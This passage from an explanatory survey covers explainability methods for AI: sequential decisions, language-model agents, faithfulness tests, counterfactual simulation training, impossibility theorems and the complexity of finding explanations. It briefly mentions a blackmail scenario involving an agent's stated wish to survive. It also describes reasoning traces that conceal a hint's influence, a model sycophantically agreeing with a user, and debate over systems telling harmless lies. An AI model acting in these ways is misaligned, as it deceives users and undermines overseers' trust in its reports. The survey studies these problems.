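Nashed and colleagues ran two studies with about 200 participants each, using short clips of simulated motorway driving. In the first, participants watched three clips and ranked seven explanations of each. Three of the explanations came from older methods based on rules of thumb, and four from the causal method. When an older method and the causal method used the same kind of information, participants preferred the causal explanation. They also preferred explanations based on the current state to those based on rewards or transition probabilities.

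One of the older methods explained a move to the right lane by noting that the car had been in the left lane. The causal explanation added that the car was two seconds from a collision in the left lane and that the right lane was empty. People preferred the causal explanation when asked how well each one would help someone understand the car. They were not tested on whether they could then predict what the car would do, so the study measured plausibility more directly than understanding.

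In the second study, one group imagined being passengers with no control, while the other could signal that they wanted to take over the driving. The only detectable difference between the groups was in how they rated explanations based on future states (p = 0.005). Ratings of trust and understanding had a correlation of 0.68. Nashed and colleagues caution that self-reported trust is a weak measure and that the simulations were not very realistic.

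### Problems that single decisions don't have

*Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the field, argues that methods designed for single decisions leave out much of what needs explaining about a sequence of actions. An attribution method can show which features of the current state led an agent to choose an action, but not how the action serves the agent's long-term goal or what the agent would do if the action went wrong.

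Between making a plan and carrying it out, something may also happen that the planner's model did not include, or the agent may change its plan. The user may want an explanation of either. Even a correct plan can be hard to communicate if it has thousands of steps.

Many of these ideas come from a 2024 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. Its report, *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2025), lists nine open questions. Several concern the audience: how much researchers need to know about human behaviour, how a system can learn what a user knows, and what to do when the system and the user describe a task in different terms. Others concern the system's behaviour, including how to explain side effects, changes of plan, and choices from a huge number of possible solutions. The participants also asked what an explanation is for,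 and whether it could help users find better plans than the system's.

The remaining question is when a system may tell a harmless lie, for example to keep an explanation simple. The participants noted that leaving something out can also be lying. On that view, describing only the most likely outcome of overtaking could count as lying, because it hides the reason for the decision.

A working group at the seminar also suggested that a system should explain itself without being asked before an irreversible action, or when the possible outcomes differ greatly in value, as they do for the car. Arbitrary choices are harder to explain, because planners often break ties at random and there may then be no reason to give.

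### Agents built on language models

A language-model agent's trajectory is the record of the instructions it reads, the text it writes, its use of tools such as a booking system, and the results those tools return. The agent usually has no explicit table of rewards or transition probabilities, so nobody can change one number and recompute its policy. The goals it writes down can't replace a reward function either, since statements about wanting to survive had almost no effect in the blackmail scenario.

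Researchers can still put contrastive questions to these agents by changing the situation and seeing what the agent does. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) shows why they have to compare the meanings of actions and not just the tokens. In its example, an agent meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. When the agent meets a lion instead, option 2 is to face it. A method that works on tokens would make option 2 more likely with the lion because the agent chose it with the bear, although the two actions are opposites. The proposed method first classifies the original action as "not courageous", then looks for a matching action in the new situation. It doesn't need access to the model's internals, but its answer depends on the classification. Hiding could also be classified as "stayed where it was", which could lead to a different match.

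Recent work on whole trajectories mostly uses attribution. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) argues that researchers should explain what led an agent to any given action, not just locate the mistake when a task fails. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) proposes a benchmark that separates the influence of user instructions, observations, tool outputs and memory on ordinary actions, unsafe actions and refusals.

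*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) makes the auditor's question part of the method. Suppose an agent cancels a customer's reservation. The customer's message shows who requested the cancellation, while a passage in the company's rules shows what permitted it. A single ranking of influences would mix the two. The paper also identifies practical obstacles. Companies often run agents on models that outsiders can reach only through an online interface, and existing methods need more computation as the trajectory gets longer and more actions are examined.

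Attribution traces an action to what came before it, but the reason for the action may be something that never happened. The car waits to avoid a collision, and because the collision never happens, it does not appear in the record. If the agent's instructions state the risk, a researcher can change that figure and run the agent again. If the risk were 1% instead of 10%, overtaking would be worth 0.79, more than the 0.5 for waiting. An agent that still waits may be very cautious, or it may not be using the figure. Repeating the test with several levels of risk would help distinguish these possibilities.

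Such tests usually need a simulated environment, because an agent can't undo a payment or a cancellation to try something else. A simulation can show what the agent would have done and what would have happened next, but only as accurately as it reproduces the real booking system and its users.

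## How can one tell whether an explanation is correct?

When two methods explain the same model output differently, we need a way to decide between them. This is hard because the correct explanation is usually unknown, which is why people need these methods.

One way to check a method's explanation is to compare it with one given by a person. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) mentions a benchmark called ERASER, in which people marked the words that justify a classification. But comparing an explanation with these marks tests whether it is plausible to people, not whether it is faithful to how the model made its prediction. Most researchers therefore use indirect tests, each with its own weakness.

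### Deleting and restoring words

In a deletion test, a researcher removes words from the text from highest to lowest attribution score and records the output's probability after each removal. The faster the probability falls, the better the ranking. An insertion test starts with the words missing and restores the highest-scoring ones first, so a good ranking makes the probability rise quickly.

Suppose the model gives the answer 8 a probability of 0.9 in the pens example (the numbers here are invented). One method ranks "for three" first, "twelve" second and "Pens" third. Deleting them in that order lowers the probability to 0.20, then 0.05, then 0.04, an average of about 0.10. A second method ranks them in the opposite order, which gives 0.88, 0.30 and 0.04, an average of about 0.41. The first ranking is better because its average is lower.

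Nguyen recommends testing an explanation by changing only the parts of the text that could receive credit and measuring the same score that is being explained. If that score is for a whole response, the researcher should re-score the original response, because generating a new one would test something else.

The main flaw is that deleting words creates text unlike anything in the model's training data. If the probability of 8 falls when the question becomes "Pens cost 2 pounds; what do cost?", the cause may be the loss of information the model needed, or just the broken sentence. Replacing the words with a padding token has a similar problem. Amara and colleagues note that such replacement favours methods that give high scores to words very different in meaning from the token.

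A deletion test is also uninformative when the output hardly depends on any particular word, because almost any explanation can then pass, as Amara and colleagues point out. Good results don't mean that the scores add up correctly, a property called completeness. Nguyen's rankings usually beat a random order even when completeness failed.

### When either of two steps is enough

Suppose a trace contains the line "12 / 3 = 4, and 4 x 2 = 8" and then, as a check, "2/3 x 12 = 8". The model answers 8 if it can read at least one of these lines and never answers 8 otherwise. Compare this with a trace in which the model needs both lines:

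| Lines present | Answers 8 if either line is enough | Answers 8 if it needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | No |
| First only | Yes | No |
| Second only | Yes | No |
| Both | Yes | Yes |

Leave-one-out deletes one line from the full trace. If either line is enough, the answer stays the same, so both lines score 0.

Shapley values, a method from game theory, are calculated by adding the lines in every possible order and averaging what each one contributes. Either line changes the result from 0 to 1 when it is added first and changes nothing when it is added second, so each has an average contribution of 0.5.

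Both results are correct. The zeros mean that removing either line alone would not have changed the answer, not that neither line mattered. The 0.5s divide the credit for the answer evenly between the two lines.

Shapley values can mislead too. If the model needs both lines, each still gets 0.5, because whichever line is added second produces the whole effect. The scores are therefore the same whether the lines can replace each other or only work together. Leave-one-out separates the two cases, since it gives each line a score of 1 when the model needs both.

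A deletion test doesn't settle which method is better. If we add a third line that has no effect, leave-one-out gives all three lines a score of 0, so a researcher might delete the useless one first, and leave-one-out would then do poorly on the test. Shapley values would rank the useless line last and do well. But leave-one-out would still be right about what happens when one line is missing.

A full list of which combinations of lines produce the answer would avoid the ambiguity. The list has four rows for two lines, but it would have about 2 × 10⁴³ rows for a trace of 144 sentences, the average length in *Thought Anchors*.

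### Planting the correct explanation

Another approach is to construct cases where the correct explanation is known in advance. Amara and colleagues propose writing pairs of sentences that differ in a decisive word. One pair consists of "My grandmother is a loving individual, however she also tends to be" and the same text with "strict" in place of "loving". An explanation of the next word should give the adjective a high score in both versions. Other pairs should lead to the same prediction for the same reason. In "After dinner, they are not hungry" and "After dinner, none of them is hungry", the explanation of "hungry" should point to the negation both times.

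The weakness of this test is that its writer knows which word should matter to a competent reader, but not which word the model used. If the model ignored the adjective, a faithful explanation would fail the test. Researchers should therefore first check that changing the adjective changes the prediction.

Even when researchers know which word is decisive, they know only part of the correct explanation. Amara and colleagues note that nobody can say what scores the other words should get, or how high the decisive word must score for the explanation to count as correct. It is also hard to change only one thing in a sentence. Replacing "their friends" with "them" in "The students saw their friends after class" is meant to change only the grammar, but it also removes the information about whom the students saw.

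The hint tests described earlier add a possible cause to the prompt and confirm that it changed the answer. Researchers can also build a known cause into the model itself. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava edited facts stored in models, so that they knew which of two explanations matched the edited model. They then checked whether common measures of faithfulness scored that explanation higher. The measures' performance varied across tasks and models, so a measure that works in one setting still needs checking in another. A model may also use an edited fact differently from one it learned in training, so a measure that works on edited models may not work on ordinary ones.

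### What has improved since 2024

Amara and colleagues listed 17 challenges. Six are about creating test data, four about designing explanations, and seven about evaluating them. Later methods have made some of these challenges less serious.

One challenge was randomness, which resampling addresses by measuring the whole distribution of answers. Another was how to score a word that the model splits into several tokens, such as "Himal" and "ayas" for "Himalayas". Methods that score whole sentences mostly avoid this problem. Choosing which output to explain still takes judgement, but Nguyen's Attribution Contract at least requires researchers to state their choice.

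Resampling makes broken text a smaller problem because the model writes the replacement itself. This works for the model's own steps, but deleting part of a user's prompt can still produce odd text.

The choice of cut-offs remains arbitrary. Amara and colleagues noted that someone has to decide how different a replacement word should be from the original, and Bogdan and colleagues later had to make the same decision for whole sentences. There is also still no complete ground truth, and Amara and colleagues doubted that any set of test sentences could cover every property that matters.

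### Predicting answers to other questions

A correct explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in a different case. A reader who learns that the model divided twelve pens into groups of three and priced each group at 2 pounds should expect it to answer 10 for fifteen pens. Researchers call this property counterfactual simulatability.

To test an explanation, researchers show a person or a second model, called the simulator, the original question, the model's answer and the explanation. The simulator then predicts the model's answer to a changed question. It also predicts the answer without seeing the explanation, to check whether it could have guessed anyway. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, call an explanation actively helpful if the simulator is right only when it sees the explanation, and actively harmful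 if it is right only when it does not.

The result depends heavily on which changed questions are used. Almost any simulator would expect 10 for fifteen pens, with or without an explanation. For their more general tests, Hase and Potts therefore kept only questions on which the model and the simulator disagreed about the correct answer. A more basic flaw is that an explanation can support good predictions without describing how the model works. "This model always gets simple sums right" would also lead a simulator to predict 10, but it doesn't describe the model's method.

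Hase and Potts turned the test into a training method. They collected questions in two versions, one with a hint and one without, and had the model answer both. A simulator read the model's reasoning from the version with the hint and predicted its answer to the version without it. If the prediction was wrong, the model had up to ten attempts to rewrite its reasoning to state the hint's influence so that the simulator would predict correctly. They then trained the model to make the successful reasoning more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely.

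The training also penalised false confessions, in which the model claims that a hint influenced it when it did not. To measure both kinds of error, Hase and Potts used the geometric mean:

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)

A simulator that never flags an answer as influenced by a hint scores 0, even if hints rarely change the answer. With the open model gpt-oss-120b, training raised this score by 31 to 48 percentage points on four datasets. On one dataset of logical entailment problems, the simulator detected 12% of influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with fewer than 3% false alarms. Training worked much better than telling a model to be faithful or even describing the test to it.

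In one example, a woman has eaten a doughnut that her husband was saving for the morning. She asks whether this was morally unacceptable and adds that she thinks it wasn't. The model agrees with her, but answers that it was unacceptable when her opinion is left out of the prompt. Before training, the model reasoned that the offence was minor. After training, it argued that eating the doughnut was unacceptable, but wrote that it would adjust its response to match her view. In the earlier reasoning that Hase and Potts print, the model mentions her opinion but does not write that it changed the answer. They say that this reasoning did not mention her opinion.

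The new reasoning makes the switch predictable, which helps anyone monitoring the model, but this is weaker evidence that the text describes how the network reached its answer. That is because the rewriting procedure inserted admissions of this kind, and the model may have learned when to add one without otherwise reporting its reasoning more accurately.

The improvement carried over to new hints of the same type, but barely to hints against an answer, such as a comment marking one option as incorrect. In a test with a Qwen3 model, the score for hints in favour of an answer rose from 34% to 72%, while the score for hints against one rose only from 53% to 57%.

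Separate training on more general changes, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most, raised the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict even without the reasoning. Training on hints did not help with these general changes, nor did training on general changes help with hints.

### Can people follow the reasoning?

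The simulators in these experiments were language models, so the results don't show whether a person would make better predictions. Levy and colleagues (2025) studied human readers. They changed the text of a reasoning trace to measure which steps influenced later ones, then asked people to identify the influential steps from the trace alone. The participants did only slightly better than chance.

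This task differs from finding the steps that changed the final answer, which Du and colleagues' language-model judges were also bad at. It is arguably easier for a reader, since written arguments usually make clear which line follows from which. If people can't identify even these links, their feeling that they understand a trace is poor evidence that they do.

### What attribution scores can't guarantee

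Better tests may not be enough, because some methods provably can't answer certain questions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies questions about how a small change to one input feature affects the output, such as whether a higher credit score would help a loan applicant.

A score can be accurate as a comparison with a baseline but useless for deciding whether to increase an input. Consider two models with one input, x, whose outputs at x = 1 are compared with a baseline of x = 0. The first model's output always equals x. The second model's output rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls, passing through 1 at x = 1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 1, so any complete method gives x a score of 1 in both. Yet increasing x slightly from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

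The theorem covers much more complicated models, under these conditions:

- **Completeness:** as defined earlier, though the baseline output may be an average over several inputs.
- **Linearity:** if the model just adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.
- **Range:** the feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about.
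- **Flexibility:** the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviours in question near the input with different behaviour further away. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, are both complete and linear. Suppose a user relies only on such scores to decide whether a model has a certain behaviour. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly ruling it out when it is absent. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in the worst case,

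specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. A rule that always detects the behaviour can never rule it out.

The worst case covers every model in the class, including contrived ones, so explanation methods might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested the methods on small networks, using five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simple gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images. None of the experiments used text, so they don't show how often the problem affects language models.

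The theorem also doesn't make attribution scores meaningless, since they still account for the difference from the baseline. Nguyen points out that Integrated Gradients can fall outside the theorem on a mixture-of-experts model, because its scores there are not complete. But this doesn't make the scores any more reliable.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on changed inputs. In their example, a user wants to know whether a model responds to small changes in any of ten features. If the output can't change faster than the features do, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a response more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Resampling also runs the model on changed inputs, so it too requires many runs.

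*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a related limit for features that tend to occur together. If two features carry nearly the same information, one model may rely on the first and an equally accurate model on the second. A ranking that always puts the same feature on top must be wrong about one of the models. A ranking that is right about both must differ between them, and declaring a tie leaves the order undecided. This limit matters when an explanation needs to hold after retraining, but it doesn't prevent explaining one fixed model.

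### When several explanations fit

Even perfect agreement with a model's behaviour may not show which explanation is correct. For example, a network might read the positions of two switches and answer yes if exactly one is up. It could check whether at least one switch is up and whether both are, and answer yes if the first is true and the second is false. Or it could check whether only the left switch is up and whether only the right one is, and answer yes if either is true. Both procedures give the same answers for all four combinations of switch positions.

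Looking inside the network does not always show whether an explanation is correct. Méloux and colleagues (2025), whose work Nguyen cites, tested this on networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough to search exhaustively for explanations. In one search, they looked for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then worked out what it calculates. In the other, they started from a possible algorithm and looked for a part of the network that carries it out.

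For the second approach, they swapped activations between runs on different inputs and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Replacing "Texas" with "California" provides the same kind of evidence. Several algorithms passed this test perfectly, and a single algorithm could match several different parts of the same network. The first approach also produced several circuits for one behaviour and several interpretations of one circuit.

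Exhaustive searches of this kind are impossible in a large language model, so nobody knows how many rival explanations a typical circuit graph has. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) reports that researchers can also get different circuits for the same language-model behaviour, depending on how they analyse it.

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. If two accounts both predict the model's answers and show how to change them, a user can work with either. Both may even be true. In the trace with the redundant check, "the first line was enough" and "the second line was enough" are both correct.

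This is a good reply for someone who wants to predict or control the model. It is less useful to someone who wants to know what the model actually did, because the two procedures for the switches involve different intermediate results. A developer who removes the part that supposedly detects "both are up" needs that part to exist. More kinds of evidence, such as whether an explanation predicts the effects of many different interventions, can rule out some rivals, but passing more tests doesn't prove that no other explanation would pass them.

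### The cost of finding the smallest explanation

Short explanations are easier to read, so researchers often look for the smallest set of inputs or network components that accounts for an output. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proves how computationally hard several of these searches are for models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs.

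A "sufficient reason" is a set of input values that guarantees the output, whatever the other inputs are. For example, if an automatic system rejects every paper that has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, those two facts are a sufficient reason for a rejection, regardless of the paper's content. The same rejection can have several sufficient reasons, just as either line was enough in the redundant trace.

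The results differ sharply between a perceptron, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, and a network with several layers:

| Task | Perceptron | Multi-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest change that alters the output | Efficient | NP-complete |
| Check whether a set of values is a sufficient reason | Efficient | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | Efficient | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
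| Count how many ways of filling in the missing inputs give a "yes" | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Efficient" means that the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows an efficient method for any of the other entries, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Finding the smallest sufficient reason belongs to a class of problems that they believe is even harder than the NP-complete problems.

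A proposed reason is difficult to check because it must hold however the remaining inputs are filled in. With 40 yes-or-no inputs, a reason that fixes ten of them leaves 2³⁰, or about a billion, ways to fill in the rest. A single exception disproves the reason, but confirming it may require ruling out an exception in all billion cases. Finding the smallest reason also requires searching through the possible sets of inputs, and there are about 850 million ways to choose ten inputs from 40.

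Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, found that many versions of the search for small circuits are also intractable. One can instead remove one component at a time until removing any other would change the behaviour. The result may not be the smallest circuit, because if two components cancel each other out, removing either one could change the output while removing both would not. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that such weaker kinds of minimal circuit take relatively few evaluations to find, but there is no guarantee that a smaller part of the circuit wouldn't produce the same behaviour.

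These are worst-case results, and many real networks may be easier to analyse. An explanation also doesn't have to be the smallest one to be useful. If twelve words determine an answer, knowing them is helpful even if nine would have been enough.

Even if the explanation doesn't have to be the smallest, confirming that the twelve words are sufficient can be intractable. In practice, researchers can only test a sample. If 300 random ways of filling in the other words all leave the answer unchanged, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such texts would change it. But the texts that do change it could include the ones users are most likely to write, because random combinations of words don't look much like real questions.
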